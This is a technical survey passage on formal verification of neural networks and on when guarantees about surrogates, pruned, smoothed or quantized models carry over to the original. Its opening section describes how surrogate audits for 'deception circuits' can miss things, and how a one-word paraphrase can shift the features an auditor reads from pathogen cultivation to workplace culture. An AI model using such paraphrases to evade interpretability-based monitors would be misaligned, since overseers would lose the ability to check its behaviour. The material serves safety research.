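The surrogates most often used on large language models imitate internal vectors rather than decisions, and do so only approximately. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) call the resulting difficulty the proxy fidelity problem in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internal workings of neural networks. Because two networks can produce the same outputs with different internal algorithms, a surrogate may contain circuits that the original lacks or be missing some that it has.

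In their example, researchers running a safety check look for "deception circuits" in a surrogate and find none. They argue that this establishes only that the search of the surrogate found nothing, which is far from a useful guarantee about the original model.

Ladner and Althoff give evidence that small wording changes can seriously undermine audits based on a model's most active features. In one example, the most active features for a sentence concern cultivating a pathogen, so an auditor reading them would block the request. After a small paraphrase, the most active features concern workplace culture, and the same auditor would allow it. For GPT-2's sparse autoencoder, they compared the 20 most active features before and after replacing one word with a synonym. In the worst layer, only 27% of the features that appeared in either list appeared in both.

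A surrogate's features may change under a paraphrase because the model itself reacted to it. Ladner and Althoff accept this, and report that 21% of the one-word replacements changed the underlying model's next-token prediction. Unstable features therefore don't prove that a surrogate is unfaithful, and a surrogate that always showed the same harmless features would be perfectly stable without being faithful.

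They therefore measured the gap directly, by proving a limit on how far any entry of the surrogate's output can be from the matching entry of the vector it imitates. In GPT-2 the gap grows with depth, and they argue that in later layers it may be too large for meaningful interpretation. Their attacks also found inputs with larger gaps in those layers, so loose proofs are not the only cause. Retraining the layer-6 autoencoder with the verifier's bounds in the training objective cut the proved limit by about 90%. Even then, only two or three of the top 20 features could be proved to stay in place, which they attribute to the model's own fragility.

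A limit on output differences doesn't establish which algorithm the original uses. A surrogate could match an MLP layer's outputs exactly but compute them in another way. Matching every layer separately narrows the possibilities, since any difference must then lie within a layer. Barez and colleagues suggest two remedies. One is to swap internal values in both networks and check whether the effects correspond. The other is a theoretical limit on how much the internal computations can differ for a given quality of imitation. The first is better suited to cases where a search has found a candidate circuit, which researchers can test by intervening on the original, than to cases where it has found none.

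A surrogate can also be a step in a proof about the original. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) develops this idea from compact proofs, using a crosscoder, a surrogate that reconstructs the activations of many layers from one set of features. Let a be the model's final activation, r the crosscoder's reconstruction of it and y the correct output. Then

model's error = ‖a − y‖ ≤ ‖a − r‖ + ‖r − y‖

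The last term can be computed directly. The other is the gap between model and surrogate, which the proof bounds layer by layer:

gap after layer l ≤ K × (gap after layer l − 1) + new error at layer l

Here K is the largest factor by which the layer can stretch the difference between two inputs. If K is 2 for every layer and each layer adds an error of 0.1, the limit on the total error is 0.1 after one layer, 0.3 after two and 0.7 after three. After twelve layers it is about 410, which would be too large to be useful.

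The method gives informative bounds for a single MLP layer but not for a full model. The main experiments used a story-writing model with 33 million parameters. Part of the new error comes from several features acting on the same neuron, so the researchers trained crosscoders to avoid this. The training raised the strongest feature's average share of the activity at a neuron from 30% to 80%, but it also raised the reconstruction error by 20%. It changes only the crosscoder, so any bound it tightens still applies to the original model.

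### Randomized smoothing

Randomized smoothing is a clear case of a constructed artefact, and it works with networks far larger than most verifiers can handle. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, start with any classifier f, called the base classifier, and define a new one, g:

g(x) = the class c for which P(f(x + ε) = c) is largest

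Here ε is Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ in every input coordinate. g returns the answer that f gives most often across all possible noisy copies of the image.

Let p_A be the probability of the most common answer and p_B that of the runner-up. Cohen and colleagues prove that g gives the same answer for every input closer to x than

R = (σ/2) × (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

The function Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into the matching number of standard deviations on a normal curve. If σ = 0.5 and f classifies 90% of the noisy copies as "cat" and 10% as "dog", then Φ⁻¹(0.9) is about 1.28 and Φ⁻¹(0.1) is about −1.28, so R = 0.25 × 2.56, or about 0.64. With pixel values from 0 to 1, the guarantee covers an attacker who changes one pixel by about 163 of its 255 brightness levels, or 1,000 pixels by about 5 levels each.

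The proof works because moving x a short distance moves the cloud of noisy copies only slightly, so the old and new clouds overlap. Cohen and colleagues find the base classifier that would lose the most "cat" answers from this move. Even for that classifier, the probability of "cat" after a move of length s is Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − s/σ), where Φ is the normal curve's cumulative probability. In the example, this probability is 61% at a distance of 0.5 and falls to 50% at 0.64. The argument uses only the two probabilities, so the size and design of f don't matter.

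The certificate covers g, and f may be wrong even at the certified point. A colour image of 224 × 224 pixels has 150,528 numbers. With σ = 0.5, the noise almost always moves the image a distance of about 194, so practically none of the noisy copies are near x. If we change f to answer "dog" for every image within a distance of 100 from x, the two probabilities barely change, so g still answers "cat" with the same radius. But f is now wrong at x and at every other point in the certified region.

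The opposite failure matters more in practice. A base classifier trained without noisy images may classify x correctly but misclassify the noisy copies. Cohen and colleagues therefore train f on noisy images, and *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) confirms that useful certificates generally require a base classifier trained for noise or robustness. A company that already has an ordinary classifier may have to retrain it before smoothing it, which puts the certified model two modifications away from the original.

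Noise also lowers accuracy. On ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories, the smoothed classifiers of Cohen and colleagues correctly classified 67% of images at σ = 0.25, 57% at σ = 0.5 and 44% at σ = 1.

Nobody can calculate g exactly for a neural network, so the method estimates the probabilities from samples. To certify an ImageNet image, Cohen and colleagues used 100,000 noisy copies, which took 110 seconds and left at most a 0.1% chance that the certificate was wrong. For everyday predictions, they used far fewer copies and let the program abstain when the vote was close. An attacker may be able to force it to abstain even inside the certified radius. A deployed system therefore runs an approximation of g, and its guarantees hold only with high probability.

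Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski (2026), in *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?*, propose a check that needs one run of the network per image, plus 50 to choose the answer, compared with about 2,000 for their baseline. At a radius of 0.14, the check approves 56% of ImageNet images and the baseline approves 70%. The check guarantees that, on average, at most 5% of future inputs will be approved even though an attack has changed the answer, but it guarantees nothing about any particular image.

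Smoothing can change behaviour in more obvious ways when the output isn't a class. In *Clustered Randomized Smoothing for Stochastic Prediction Functions*, Figueiredo, Mathiesen and colleagues (2026) describe a system that predicts whether another car will turn left before the user's car passes or wait until afterwards. Averaging over noisy inputs can produce a path between the two that matches neither. They avoid this by grouping similar predictions and smoothing each group separately. In a drone-control test, this reduced collisions by 90% compared with the best earlier smoothing method.

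Even a robustness certificate for the deployed model doesn't show that the model's answer is right. Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025) point out in *Position* that these certificates only give a minimum distance to the nearest input that gets a different answer. A classifier that gave every input the same class with probability 0.75 would get a certificate everywhere, and an image that an attacker has already altered can get one too. They warn that users may take such certificates as proof of security and neglect other defences.

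### Training for verifiability and repair

Developers can also make a network easier to verify while training it. Cullen and colleagues explain that methods that pass bounds through each layer usually add a term to the training objective that rewards tight bounds, and that these methods work only with certain architectures. Training this way can weaken the network. Cohen and colleagues quote an earlier paper reporting that its method often drove many weights to exactly zero. In a comparison by Zargarbashi and colleagues, a verification-based network reached 35% certified accuracy on ImageNet, compared with 56% for smoothing, although the verification-based network needed only one run per image and the two networks had different architectures.

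If a developer trains this way from the start, there may be no earlier original to consider, because the guarantee covers the network the developer releases. If the developer retrains an existing model, it is again unclear what the guarantee establishes about the original.

Network repair makes small changes to a trained network to force particular answers. In *Incorrect by Construction*, Papusha, Wu and colleagues (2020) used a solver to adjust a digit classifier's biases, the constants added in each layer. They required the classifier to keep its correct answers on ten images and to label one image of a 1 as a 7, to show that the method could plant errors as well as fix them. The solver found changes that met these requirements. If none had existed, it would have returned a proof that they were impossible to meet by adjusting the biases in the ways allowed.

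The guarantee covers only those eleven images. Forcing one answer also changed many answers outside the guarantee. Averaged over two such experiments, overall accuracy fell from 93.0% to 87.4%, and accuracy on 1s fell from 97.6% to 73.9%.

### The case for building a model to verify

Somani's conclusion that at scale "we must build the object we can verify" can be set out as an argument with five premises:

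1. A proof about a network needs an encoding of it that a verifier can process.
2. Trained networks of GPT-2's size are too hard to encode.
3. Small circuits extracted from such networks don't reproduce the behaviour exactly.
4. A proof about a surrogate applies to the network only if someone also proves the teacher link, which is just as hard.
5. Targeted edits can remove the obstacles.

How strong the second premise is depends on the property being verified. The first-layer certificates of Zhang and colleagues apply to the unmodified GPT-2 small, so some facts about a network of that size can already be proved. The premise is much stronger for behaviour that involves the whole network, where compact proofs and crosscoder bounds both become too loose to be useful, although better verifiers could weaken the premise there too.

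Somani supports the third premise with evidence from a bracket task at GPT-2 scale. One circuit was right on all the prompts used to select it but on only 247 of 256 new ones. The next got 255 of 256. The third got all 512 of its new prompts right, but only by keeping all 144 attention heads, so it was not a small circuit. These results, and similar ones for quotation marks, come from a single model and a method that sets deleted parts to zero, so they don't show that every extraction method would fail.

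The fourth premise holds for domains that are too large to list or that contain continuous ranges of inputs. It fails when every input can be listed, because running the network on all of them shows whether the teacher link holds, apart from rounding.

The argument therefore supports only the narrower conclusion that, with current methods, a proof about behaviour that involves a whole network of this size, over a domain too large to list, will probably require changing the network.

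Critics can accept this and still object that the modified model performs worse or needs more computation. Somani's model had only a modest rise in perplexity, but smoothing can greatly reduce accuracy and require thousands of runs per input. Critics can also object that the company may not deploy the artefact. Barez and colleagues expect post-hoc analysis to remain important in the medium term because deployed systems still use conventional architectures not designed to be interpretable.

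The company could deploy the artefact itself. This works well for smoothing if users will accept slower and less accurate answers. It works less well for Somani's model, because the verified circuit can do little except choose between two quotation marks. A company would presumably deploy the full calibrated network instead. To benefit from the proofs, it would have to send every choice of closing mark to the circuit, and even then the proofs would cover only the listed prompts.

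Deploying the replacement also doesn't help if the question is about the original. A developer planning a new product may only need to know that a model with some property can be built, but an auditor investigating a model that people already use needs to know what that model learned, which a proof about its replacement doesn't establish.

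## When a guarantee carries over to the original

A proof about a modified model can still establish something about the original, but only with a second proved fact that connects the two. Let f be the original and g the modified model. The argument has this form:

1. g has property P on every input in D.
2. f and g stand in relation R on every input in D′.
3. Therefore f has property P′ on every input in D ∩ D′, the inputs that belong to both sets.

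The relation R is a *transfer condition*. P′ is often weaker than P, and D ∩ D′ is often smaller than D. In *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks*, Elboher, Isac and colleagues (2025) write the argument as a formal proof rule for a network and a simplified version of it, and warn that "a proof over the abstract network alone is insufficient".

### A pruning example

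Suppose the original takes one number x between 0 and 1 and scores two answers:

A = 1 + x

B = 30 · ReLU(x − 0.9)

B's score is 0 until x reaches 0.9 and then rises steeply. An engineer notices that this part of the network is rarely active and prunes the weight of 30, so B's score is now always 0. The pruned model picks A on every input with a margin of 1 + x, which is at least 1, and any verifier can prove this. But at x = 1 the original model scores A at 2 and B at 3, so it picks B.

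The original switches to B at x = 28/29, or about 0.966, where 1 + x = 30x − 27. The two models therefore disagree on the last 3.4% of the range, and a test on 20 random inputs would miss the disagreement about half the time.

The proof about the pruned model establishes nothing about the original without some fact about the deleted weight, because the proof would be the same whatever that weight had been. If the weight had been −30, the original would always have picked A, but if it had been 3,000, the original would have switched to B just above 0.9.

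A strong certificate for a pruned model can be misleading about the original. *Pruning Cannot Hurt Robustness* (2025) proves that deleting weights from certain decision-making networks never worsens one kind of robustness bound, which depends on how fast the output can change as the input changes. In the example, the steepest score rises by 30 per unit of x before pruning and by 1 afterwards. The pruned model gets a better certificate because the engineer deleted the part that made the original fragile.

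### Equal outputs and equal rankings

The simplest case is when f and g give the same scores on every input in a set. Any guarantee about g's outputs on that set then also holds for f. In the example, the two models agree exactly up to x = 0.9, so the original picks A with a margin of at least 1 on every input from 0 to 0.9.

Engineers can look for deletions that keep this equality. In *Scaling Up Exact Neural Network Compression by ReLU Stability*, Serra, Yu and colleagues (2021) use a solver to find neurons that are always off, or always on, across the whole input domain. They delete the neurons that are always off and merge those that are always on with others. They first run the training data through the network to rule out neurons that are on for one input and off for another, then use the solver only on the rest. In classifiers of handwritten digits, they removed about 20% of the neurons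 and 40% of the connections without changing the output for any possible image. They had trained those classifiers with a penalty on large weights, which makes always-on and always-off neurons more common.

Some modifications don't change the network's output for any input. Guidotti and colleagues remove batch normalization before verification by folding it into the layer before it. If a layer computes 2x + 1 and the normalization then subtracts 3 and divides by 4, a single layer that computes 0.5x − 0.5 gives the same output. Apart from rounding, a guarantee about the network before or after this step also holds for the other. Guarantees don't carry over the pruning and retraining steps in the same pipeline, because those steps change the function the network computes.

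A guarantee about which answer wins carries over if the modification keeps the scores in the same order. Dividing every score by the same positive number, called a temperature, preserves their order, so robustness guarantees carry over. Guarantees about confidence do not, because the probabilities change. For example, if the scores of two answers differ by 2, softmax gives the higher-scoring answer a probability of 0.88. A temperature of 2 reduces the difference to 1 and the probability to 0.73, so a guarantee that confidence is always at least 0.85 could hold without the temperature change but fail with it.

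### A small difference and a large margin

Most modifications change the scores in less orderly ways. Suppose someone proves that no score differs between f and g by more than τ on any input in D. This τ is a *residual bound*. Let y be the answer g chooses and j any other answer. At worst, f scores y lower than g does by τ and scores j higher by τ:

f_y(x) − f_j(x) ≥ (g_y(x) − τ) − (g_j(x) + τ) = g_y(x) − g_j(x) − 2τ

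So f's score for y minus its score for j is at least g's margin minus 2τ. If g's margin is above 2τ on every input in D, f and g have the same top-scoring output throughout D.

Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Exact and Asymptotically Complete Robust Verification of Neural Networks via Ising Solvers*, turn this into a theorem about pruning. Take all the perturbed versions of one input, and let L and U be a verifier's lower and upper limits on the pruned model's smallest margin for the correct answer. There are three possible results:

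- If L > 2τ, the original is robust.
- If U ≤ −2τ, the original is not robust.
- Otherwise, the theorem leaves the original undecided.

With τ = 0.2, the original model is robust if the pruned model's smallest margin is at least 0.5, because that is more than 2τ = 0.4. If the pruned model's smallest margin is exactly 0.3, the pruned model is robust, but the original may or may not be. A better verifier for the pruned model wouldn't help, because the uncertainty comes from τ.

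The same test also limits how robust the original can be across a whole dataset. If it shows that the original is robust on 60 of 100 images and not robust on 10, and leaves 30 undecided, then the original is robust on between 60% and 90% of the images. Li and colleagues' experiments test other parts of their method, so they don't show how many images the test leaves undecided in practice.

In the running example, if inputs range from 0 to some limit c above 0.9, the largest score difference is 30(c − 0.9), at x = c. The pruned model's smallest margin is 1, at x = 0. The test requires 1 > 60(c − 0.9), so it certifies the original model for inputs from 0 up to about 0.917.

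The factor of 2 is unnecessary here because pruning changed only B. Bounding the change in the margin directly gives the condition 1 > 30(c − 0.9), which certifies the original up to about 0.933. This is still below 28/29 (about 0.966) because it compares the pruned model's margin at one end of the range with the difference at the other. If the range is split at 0.9, the pruned margin is at least 1.9 on the upper piece, so the condition there becomes 1.9 > 30(c − 0.9), which holds up to about 0.963. Smaller pieces would bring the result arbitrarily close to 28/29.

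As with the teacher link, checking a sample of inputs isn't enough to prove a residual bound. Li and colleagues give a formula for an upper limit on τ. For each layer, it multiplies the size of the deleted weights, the largest value that can reach them in the original, and the most that later layers can magnify an error. It then adds up the results for all layers. In the example, the deleted weight is 30, the largest value reaching it is 0.1 and there are no later layers, so τ is at most 3 over the full range, and this limit is exact. If two more layers followed and each could double an error, the limit would be 12. This growth made the crosscoder bounds useless for a full model.

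A residual bound can also transfer properties that don't involve classes. *Closed-Form Robustness Bounds for Second-Order Pruning of Neural Controller Policies* (2025) bounds how far pruning can move the output of a network that controls a machine. The bound for each layer is the size of the weight change times a constant computed from the unpruned network and the size of the input. If a pruned controller provably keeps a steering angle within 10 degrees, and its output is never more than 1 degree from the original's, then the original is only guaranteed to stay within 11 degrees.

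When a network is modified several times, the residual bounds add up. If pruning moves the scores by at most 0.1 and quantization moves them by at most another 0.2, the two together move them by at most 0.3. But every modification needs a bound, and Somani's ablation identity doesn't provide one for the intact networks.

### Errors on the safe side

Some properties limit an output in only one direction, such as "the predicted speed never exceeds 4". If the modified model's output is never lower than the original's on the same input, proving this property for the modified model also proves it for the original, even if the two outputs are far apart. Researchers call such a modified model an *over-approximation*. *An Abstraction-Based Framework for Neural Network Verification* (2019) builds a smaller network of this kind by merging neurons.

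Suppose part of a network adds ReLU(2x) and ReLU(3x) for x from 0 to 1, which gives 5x. The method replaces the two neurons with one that uses the larger incoming weight and the sum of the outgoing weights. The result is 2 · ReLU(3x) = 6x, which is never less than 5x, so if a verifier proves that the merged output never exceeds 6.5, the same holds for the original. If raising a neuron's value lowers the final output, the merged neuron has to take the smaller incoming weight instead. *Tighter Abstract Queries in Neural Network Verification* (2022) describes a preparatory step that sorts neurons by their effect on the output and splits some of them without changing the network's function.

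If the limit is 5.5, the merged network breaks it at x = 1, where it outputs 6, but the original outputs only 5. This is a *spurious counterexample*, a failure of the simplified model that the original doesn't share. The usual remedy is to split some merged neurons again, which gives a larger but more accurate over-approximation, and to repeat until the verifier finds a proof or a genuine counterexample. *Neural Network Verification using Residual Reasoning* (2022) gives an example input on which the original network outputs −6, the merged network outputs 6, and a partly split network outputs 1.

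Ordinary pruning can make an output look safer than it is. In the running example, setting B to 0 does this to A by lowering its competitor's score. *Abstraction and Refinement* (2022) includes an operation that deletes a neuron but still produces an over-approximation. To delete B safely, an engineer could replace it with its largest value. Over the whole range that value is 3, which beats A everywhere, so the proof fails and inputs such as x = 0.5 are spurious counterexamples. On inputs up to 0.93, B's largest value is 0.9, so A always wins and the guarantee carries over to the original.

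Elboher and colleagues' version of this idea replaces the merged neurons with an interval, so the simplified network outputs a set of possible scores. For example, it would replace B with the interval from 0 to 3. They propose that a verifier produce two certificates, one showing that the simplified network has the property and another showing that its output set always contains the original network's output. They present the design but leave a full implementation and evaluation for later.

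### Proofs that cover a set of weights

A verifier doesn't need to compare f and g if it proves a property of every network in a set that contains both. *Provably Safe Model Updates* (2025) gives each weight a range instead of a fixed value and uses interval arithmetic to bound the outputs of every network within those ranges. Because a weight and its input can both vary, the bounds on their product are the smallest and largest of the four results from multiplying each end of one range by each end of the other (*Certified Uncertainty Propagation in One-Shot Federated Bayesian Models via Posterior Event Transport*, 2026).

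In the running example, let the deleted weight range from 0, its value in the pruned model, to 30, its value in the original. For x up to 0.93, the ReLU outputs between 0 and 0.03. Multiplying the endpoints of these two ranges gives 0, 0, 0 and 0.9, so B is at most 0.9, while A is at least 1. Every network in the set, including the original, therefore picks A on these inputs.

A proof that covers every network with weights in given ranges carries over to the original if the original's weights lie within those ranges, which is easy to check. But the proof must also cover networks that nobody uses. Suppose the guarantee is that A scores higher than B, where A always scores 0.5 and B scores w₁ − w₂. Both weights are 1 in the original and 0 in the pruned model, so B scores 0 in each and the guarantee holds. The ranges also contain the network with w₁ = 1 and w₂ = 0, where B scores 1, so the proof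 fails.

Another limit is that interval bounds get looser with depth, which keeps the certified set small (*SafeAdapt*, 2026). Weight sets are therefore better suited to small changes, such as fine-grained quantization, than to deleting large weights. A set of weights for one architecture also can't contain a network with a different structure, so this method can't carry a guarantee from Somani's normalization-free model to the version with LayerNorm.

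Carrying a guarantee from one version of a network to another works best when developers plan for it. *SafeAdapt* certifies a set of weights for a decision-making network and then restricts later training to that set, moving the weights back whenever an update would take them outside. Each new version then has the guarantee without a new proof. *Compression Aware Certified Training* (Xu and Singh, 2025) also plans ahead, training on sets of networks so that the model keeps high certified accuracy after pruning or quantization. Neither method helps an auditor if the original model was trained without such a plan.

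### Making the models agree

Engineers can also enforce agreement while the system runs. In the running example, a program could use the pruned model when x is at most 0.9 and the original otherwise. The combined system would then give the original's answer on every input but use the larger model for only a tenth of the range.

Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen (2025), in *Quantization with Guaranteed Floating-Point Neural Network Classifications*, use a quantized network's margin to decide when to switch to the original. For each class c, they prove an upper limit, d_c, on the quantized network's margin over all inputs where it chooses c but the original chooses another class. Whenever the quantized network chooses c with a margin above d_c, the original must therefore choose c too.

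If the margin is too small, the system runs a more precise version of the network and, if necessary, the original. Suppose the limits for a class are 10, 5 and 1 for the 8-bit, 12-bit and 16-bit versions, and the 8-bit version predicts that class with a margin of 2. The system skips the 12-bit version, because 2 is below its limit of 5, and runs the 16-bit version. If that version's margin is above its limit, the system accepts its answer. Otherwise, it uses the original's answer.

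Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen prove that this system gives the original's classification on every possible input. On average, it reduces the original's computation by a factor of 3.8. Ordinary quantization reduced computation by a further factor of 1.4, but its classifications sometimes differed from the original's, even on the test set. In a case study on aircraft collision avoidance, the corrected system reproduced the original's flight paths, while the ordinary quantized networks' paths deviated by about 66 miles.

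The networks were small, mostly with two hidden layers, and the solver had up to an hour and a half to compute each limit. The proof also treats the original's floating-point numbers as exact real numbers, so it doesn't account for rounding errors when the network runs.

The limit d_c can also replace 2τ in a proof. If a verifier shows that g chooses c with a margin above d_c throughout D, then f also chooses c throughout D. The smallest valid d_c is never larger than 2τ, because the two models can't disagree on any input where g's margin is above 2τ. In the running example, the models disagree only near x = 1, where the pruned margin reaches 2, so d_A is 2, compared with 6 for 2τ over the full range. But the pruned margin never rises above 2, so a runtime check that uses d_A as its threshold would send every input to the original. The method saves work only when the models disagree mainly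 where the smaller one's margin is low. Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen found this pattern with quantization, but pruning a large weight can make the models disagree where the margin is high.

This guarantee applies to the whole system, including the check and the copy of the original, so it doesn't cover the quantized network shipped alone.

A combined system can behave very differently from one of its components. In *Towards a Partial Coverage of Neural Network Explanations Using Approximation Networks*, Brassart and Simon (2025) join several small, verifiable networks to a large one, and the system answers "yes" if any of the networks does. If a small network provably ignores an applicant's gender and answers "yes", changing the gender can't turn the system's answer into "no". On some benchmarks, small networks covered more than 94% of the decisions in question. But the large network on its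 own might have answered "no". In one trial on a diabetes dataset, the combined model recognized 66% of the positive cases, while the large network alone recognized none.

### Which claims survive

Whether a claim carries over depends on the relation between the models and on the claim's logical form. A claim may apply to every input, as in "the output never exceeds 4", or only to at least one, as in "some input makes the output exceed 4".

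| Relation between f and g | Claim about every input | Claim that some input exists |
|---|---|---|
| Equal outputs | Carries over | Carries over |
| Equal rankings | Carries over if it is about decisions | Carries over if it is about decisions |
| Scores within τ | Carries over for decisions with a margin above 2τ | Carries over if g's margin on that input is above 2τ |
| g over-approximates f | Carries over if it is an upper limit | Does not carry over |
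| f and g in one set of weights | Carries over if the proof covers the whole set | Does not carry over |

An existence claim that holds for an over-approximation may not hold for the original. For example, some input makes the merged network, which computes 6x, output more than 5.5, but no input does so in the original, which computes 5x. A counterexample found in a modified model may therefore not be a counterexample for the original. Anyone with access to the original can check by running it on that input. If the original also violates the property, the counterexample is genuine, and no transfer condition is needed.

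Equal outputs are not enough to transfer a claim about a network's internal structure. In the running example, the two models have identical scores on inputs up to 0.9, but only the original has a connection to B. Similarly, transferring the claim that an edge in Somani's circuit is necessary would require proving a relation between the two networks with that edge deleted, as well as one between the intact networks.

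### Does transfer save work?

Every transfer condition requires some analysis of the original. In the running example, finding the residual bound means finding the largest value of 30 · ReLU(x − 0.9). Anyone who has that value can compare it with A directly, without the pruned model. If the original is too large to verify, it may also be too large for anyone to find a good residual bound.

Transferring a guarantee can still help when a rough analysis of the original is enough. Li and colleagues' formula needs only rough limits on the original's activations, which interval arithmetic can provide quickly, so the computationally demanding search runs only on the smaller model. This works if the modification is slight and the margins are large. The residual bound for a domain also needs to be computed only once, because it applies to every property later proved about the modified model on that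 domain.

For a model of GPT-2's size, multiplying rough limits through a dozen layers would probably give far too loose a bound. When the domain is a short list of prompts, as in Somani's case, running the original model on each one is much easier than proving a residual bound.

Another option is to verify the original directly but reuse work from a proof about the modified network. *MUC-G4* (2025) reuses work in the opposite direction, from an original network to its compressed version. While verifying the original, the solver records conflicts, which are combinations of on and off neurons that it has found to be impossible, and then uses them to shorten the search on the compressed network. Different weights can make an impossible combination possible, so a conflict from one network may not hold for another.

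Reusing verification results is simpler when the network stays the same. *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts* (2026) proves that conflicts learned while answering one question about a network remain valid for a narrower version of that question about the same network. Reusing them made verification up to 1.9 times faster.

Verifiers can also reuse the later part of a proof. Suppose a verifier has shown that the final answer is right whenever the values at layer 3 lie within certain ranges, called a template. For a new question, the verifier can stop at layer 3 if all the possible values there fall within the template. *Shared Certificates for Neural Network Verification* (2021) introduced this method and reported that up to 95% of questions matched a template.

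More recently, Das, Ugare and colleagues (2026) reported less encouraging results in *Uncovering the Limits of Proof Sharing for Neural Networks*. The standard way of using templates sped up some tasks by as much as 1.9 times but slowed others by 1% to 14%, because checking for matches took time and few questions matched. In a seven-layer network with templates at layer 3, a match saves four-sevenths of the work. If 60% of questions match, the saving is about 34%, minus the work of building and checking the templates.

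Das and colleagues trace the poor results largely to neurons whose range straddles zero. A template has to allow for every straddling neuron in every question it covers, so if different questions have different straddling neurons, it becomes too loose to prove anything. Networks trained to be verifiable generally had more matches than ordinary ones. The researchers' tool, FastCert, estimates the match rate in advance and skips templates when they are unlikely to help. It was on average 1.13 times as fast as the standard approach.

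The experiments reuse templates across many questions about one network. Reusing them between an original and a modified model is harder, because a template depends on all the layers after it. It stays valid for both models only if the modification doesn't change those layers. Even then, the verifier has to work through the original's earlier layers for each new question.

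## What it means for two networks to be equivalent

Researchers call two networks equivalent in several senses, some of which allow the networks to give different answers. In the table below, f is the original model, g is the modified model, D is the declared domain, and f_i(x) is the score f gives class i on input x.

| Relation | Exact statement |
|---|---|
| Exact functional equality | For every x in D and every class i, f_i(x) = g_i(x) |
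| ε-equivalence | For every x in D and every class i, f_i(x) and g_i(x) differ by at most ε |
| Top-1 equivalence | For every x in D, f and g give their highest score to the same class |
| δ-Top-1 equivalence | For every x in D on which f has a confidence of at least δ in some class, f and g give their highest score to the same class |
| Projected equivalence | For every x in D, f and g rank the same candidate first among the candidates in T |
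| One-way implication from f to g | For every x in D, if f's answer is correct, so is g's |

Confidence is the probability that softmax computes from the scores, and δ is at least one half. T is a fixed list of candidate answers, such as two quotation marks. The same definitions apply when g is a circuit taken from f.

Each statement begins with "for every x in D", so a single input in D can refute it. Swapping f and g changes the claim for δ-Top-1 equivalence and one-way implication. If implication holds both ways, both networks are correct on the same inputs, but their wrong answers can differ. When the right answer is "cat", f might output "dog" and g "truck".

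Most of these relations hold across a chain of modifications. If f is Top-1 equivalent to g, and g to h, then f is Top-1 equivalent to h. With ε-equivalence, the tolerances add up, as residual bounds do. But δ-Top-1 equivalence can fail along a chain. Suppose f is 95% confident in "cat", and g picks "cat" with only 60% confidence. A proof of 0.9-Top-1 equivalence from g to h doesn't cover this input, so h may pick "dog".

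### Close scores and equal decisions

Suppose f scores two classes 0.51 and 0.49, and g scores them 0.49 and 0.51. No score differs by more than 0.02, so the networks are 0.02-equivalent on this input, but they predict different classes.

Now suppose that g instead multiplies all of f's scores by ten, so it scores the classes 5.1 and 4.9 where f scores them 0.51 and 0.49. As with a temperature change, every decision stays the same, so the networks are Top-1 equivalent, but their scores for the first class differ by 4.59.

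Teuber and colleagues found the same mismatch in real networks. When they compared pruned digit classifiers with their originals, the ε-equivalence and Top-1 results sometimes differed. The right choice depends on how people use the output. A steering controller outputs an angle rather than a class, so the two networks' angles need to be close. Top-1 equivalence is enough for an app that shows only the top label, but an app that also shows the confidence needs close scores as well.

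Two networks can share a verified property without being equivalent in any of these senses. If the property is that the output stays below 4, both networks have it even if one outputs 1 and the other outputs 3 for the same input. *MUC-G4* checks whether a compressed network still has a property verified for the original, reusing parts of the original proof.

### Agreement on two candidates

Projected equivalence ignores every answer outside T. Suppose T contains only the single and double quotation marks. Network f scores the single mark 3, the double mark 1 and the word "the" 2, while g scores them 3, 1 and 9. Their projected decisions agree because both score the single mark higher than the double mark. But f would output the single mark next, and g would output "the". With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, this comparison leaves 49,998 of each network's scores unchecked.

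Top-1 equivalence doesn't imply projected equivalence either. If f's scores are 3, 1 and 9 and g's are 1, 3 and 9, both networks output "the", but they rank the two marks differently. To get from projected to Top-1 equivalence, one would also have to prove that the chosen mark scores higher than every other token in both networks.

### Matching the original or matching a program

Somani proved that the circuit C is equivalent to the reference program P. Somani's separate condition for C to be faithful to M, the model it came from, is that d(C, x) = d(M, x) for every x in D, where d is again the projected decision.

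Suppose D has ten prompts and M gets nine of them right. A faithful circuit gets the same nine right and makes the same mistake on the tenth. A circuit equivalent to P gets all ten right, so it disagrees with M on the tenth, and its perfect score is evidence that it is unfaithful.

The two conditions coincide only if M is right on all of D. The full calibrated model was right on all 1,280 prompts when Somani ran it, so the circuit is faithful to it on those prompts, although only the circuit's answers have been proved correct.

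### From closeness to confidence

ε-equivalence does guarantee equal decisions wherever the original is confident enough. Let y be f's answer and p its confidence in y:

p = e^(f_y) / (e^(f_1) + e^(f_2) + … + e^(f_n))

Choose any competing class j and drop every term from the denominator except those for y and j. A smaller denominator makes the fraction larger, so

p ≤ e^(f_y) / (e^(f_y) + e^(f_j)) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(f_y − f_j)))

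Solving for the lead of y over j gives

f_y − f_j ≥ ln(p / (1 − p))

Teuber and colleagues prove this inequality and build their verifier on it. If p is 0.9, for example, y leads every other class by at least ln 9, or about 2.2.

Now suppose f and g are ε-equivalent. Then ε is a residual bound, so y's lead is at most 2ε smaller in g. It stays positive if ln(p / (1 − p)) is greater than 2ε, which is the same as

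p > 1 / (1 + e^(−2ε))

| ε | Confidence above which f and g must agree |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.55 |
| 0.5 | 0.73 |
| 1 | 0.88 |
| 2 | 0.98 |

ε-equivalence therefore implies δ-Top-1 equivalence for every δ above the threshold. The argument also works with g's confidence in place of f's, so an engineer who ships only the compressed network can check the threshold while it runs. It doesn't matter whether the network is overconfident, because the proof uses only the scores.

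With two classes, the confidence threshold can't be lowered. If ε is 1 and f's scores are 2 and 0, its confidence is 88%, and g could score both classes 1. With more classes, the threshold is stricter than necessary. If f's top class leads each of nine others by 2.2, its confidence is only about 50%, but g must agree because the margin exceeds 2ε = 2. When the scores are available, it is better to compare the margin with 2ε directly, as in the test for carrying a guarantee over to the original.

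### Joining two networks

An ordinary verifier can check equivalence once the two networks are joined into one. The joined network sends the same input to f and g and subtracts one set of scores from the other in an extra final layer. The verifier then searches D for an input that makes some difference larger than ε. For Top-1 equivalence, it searches for an input on which f prefers one class and g prefers another.

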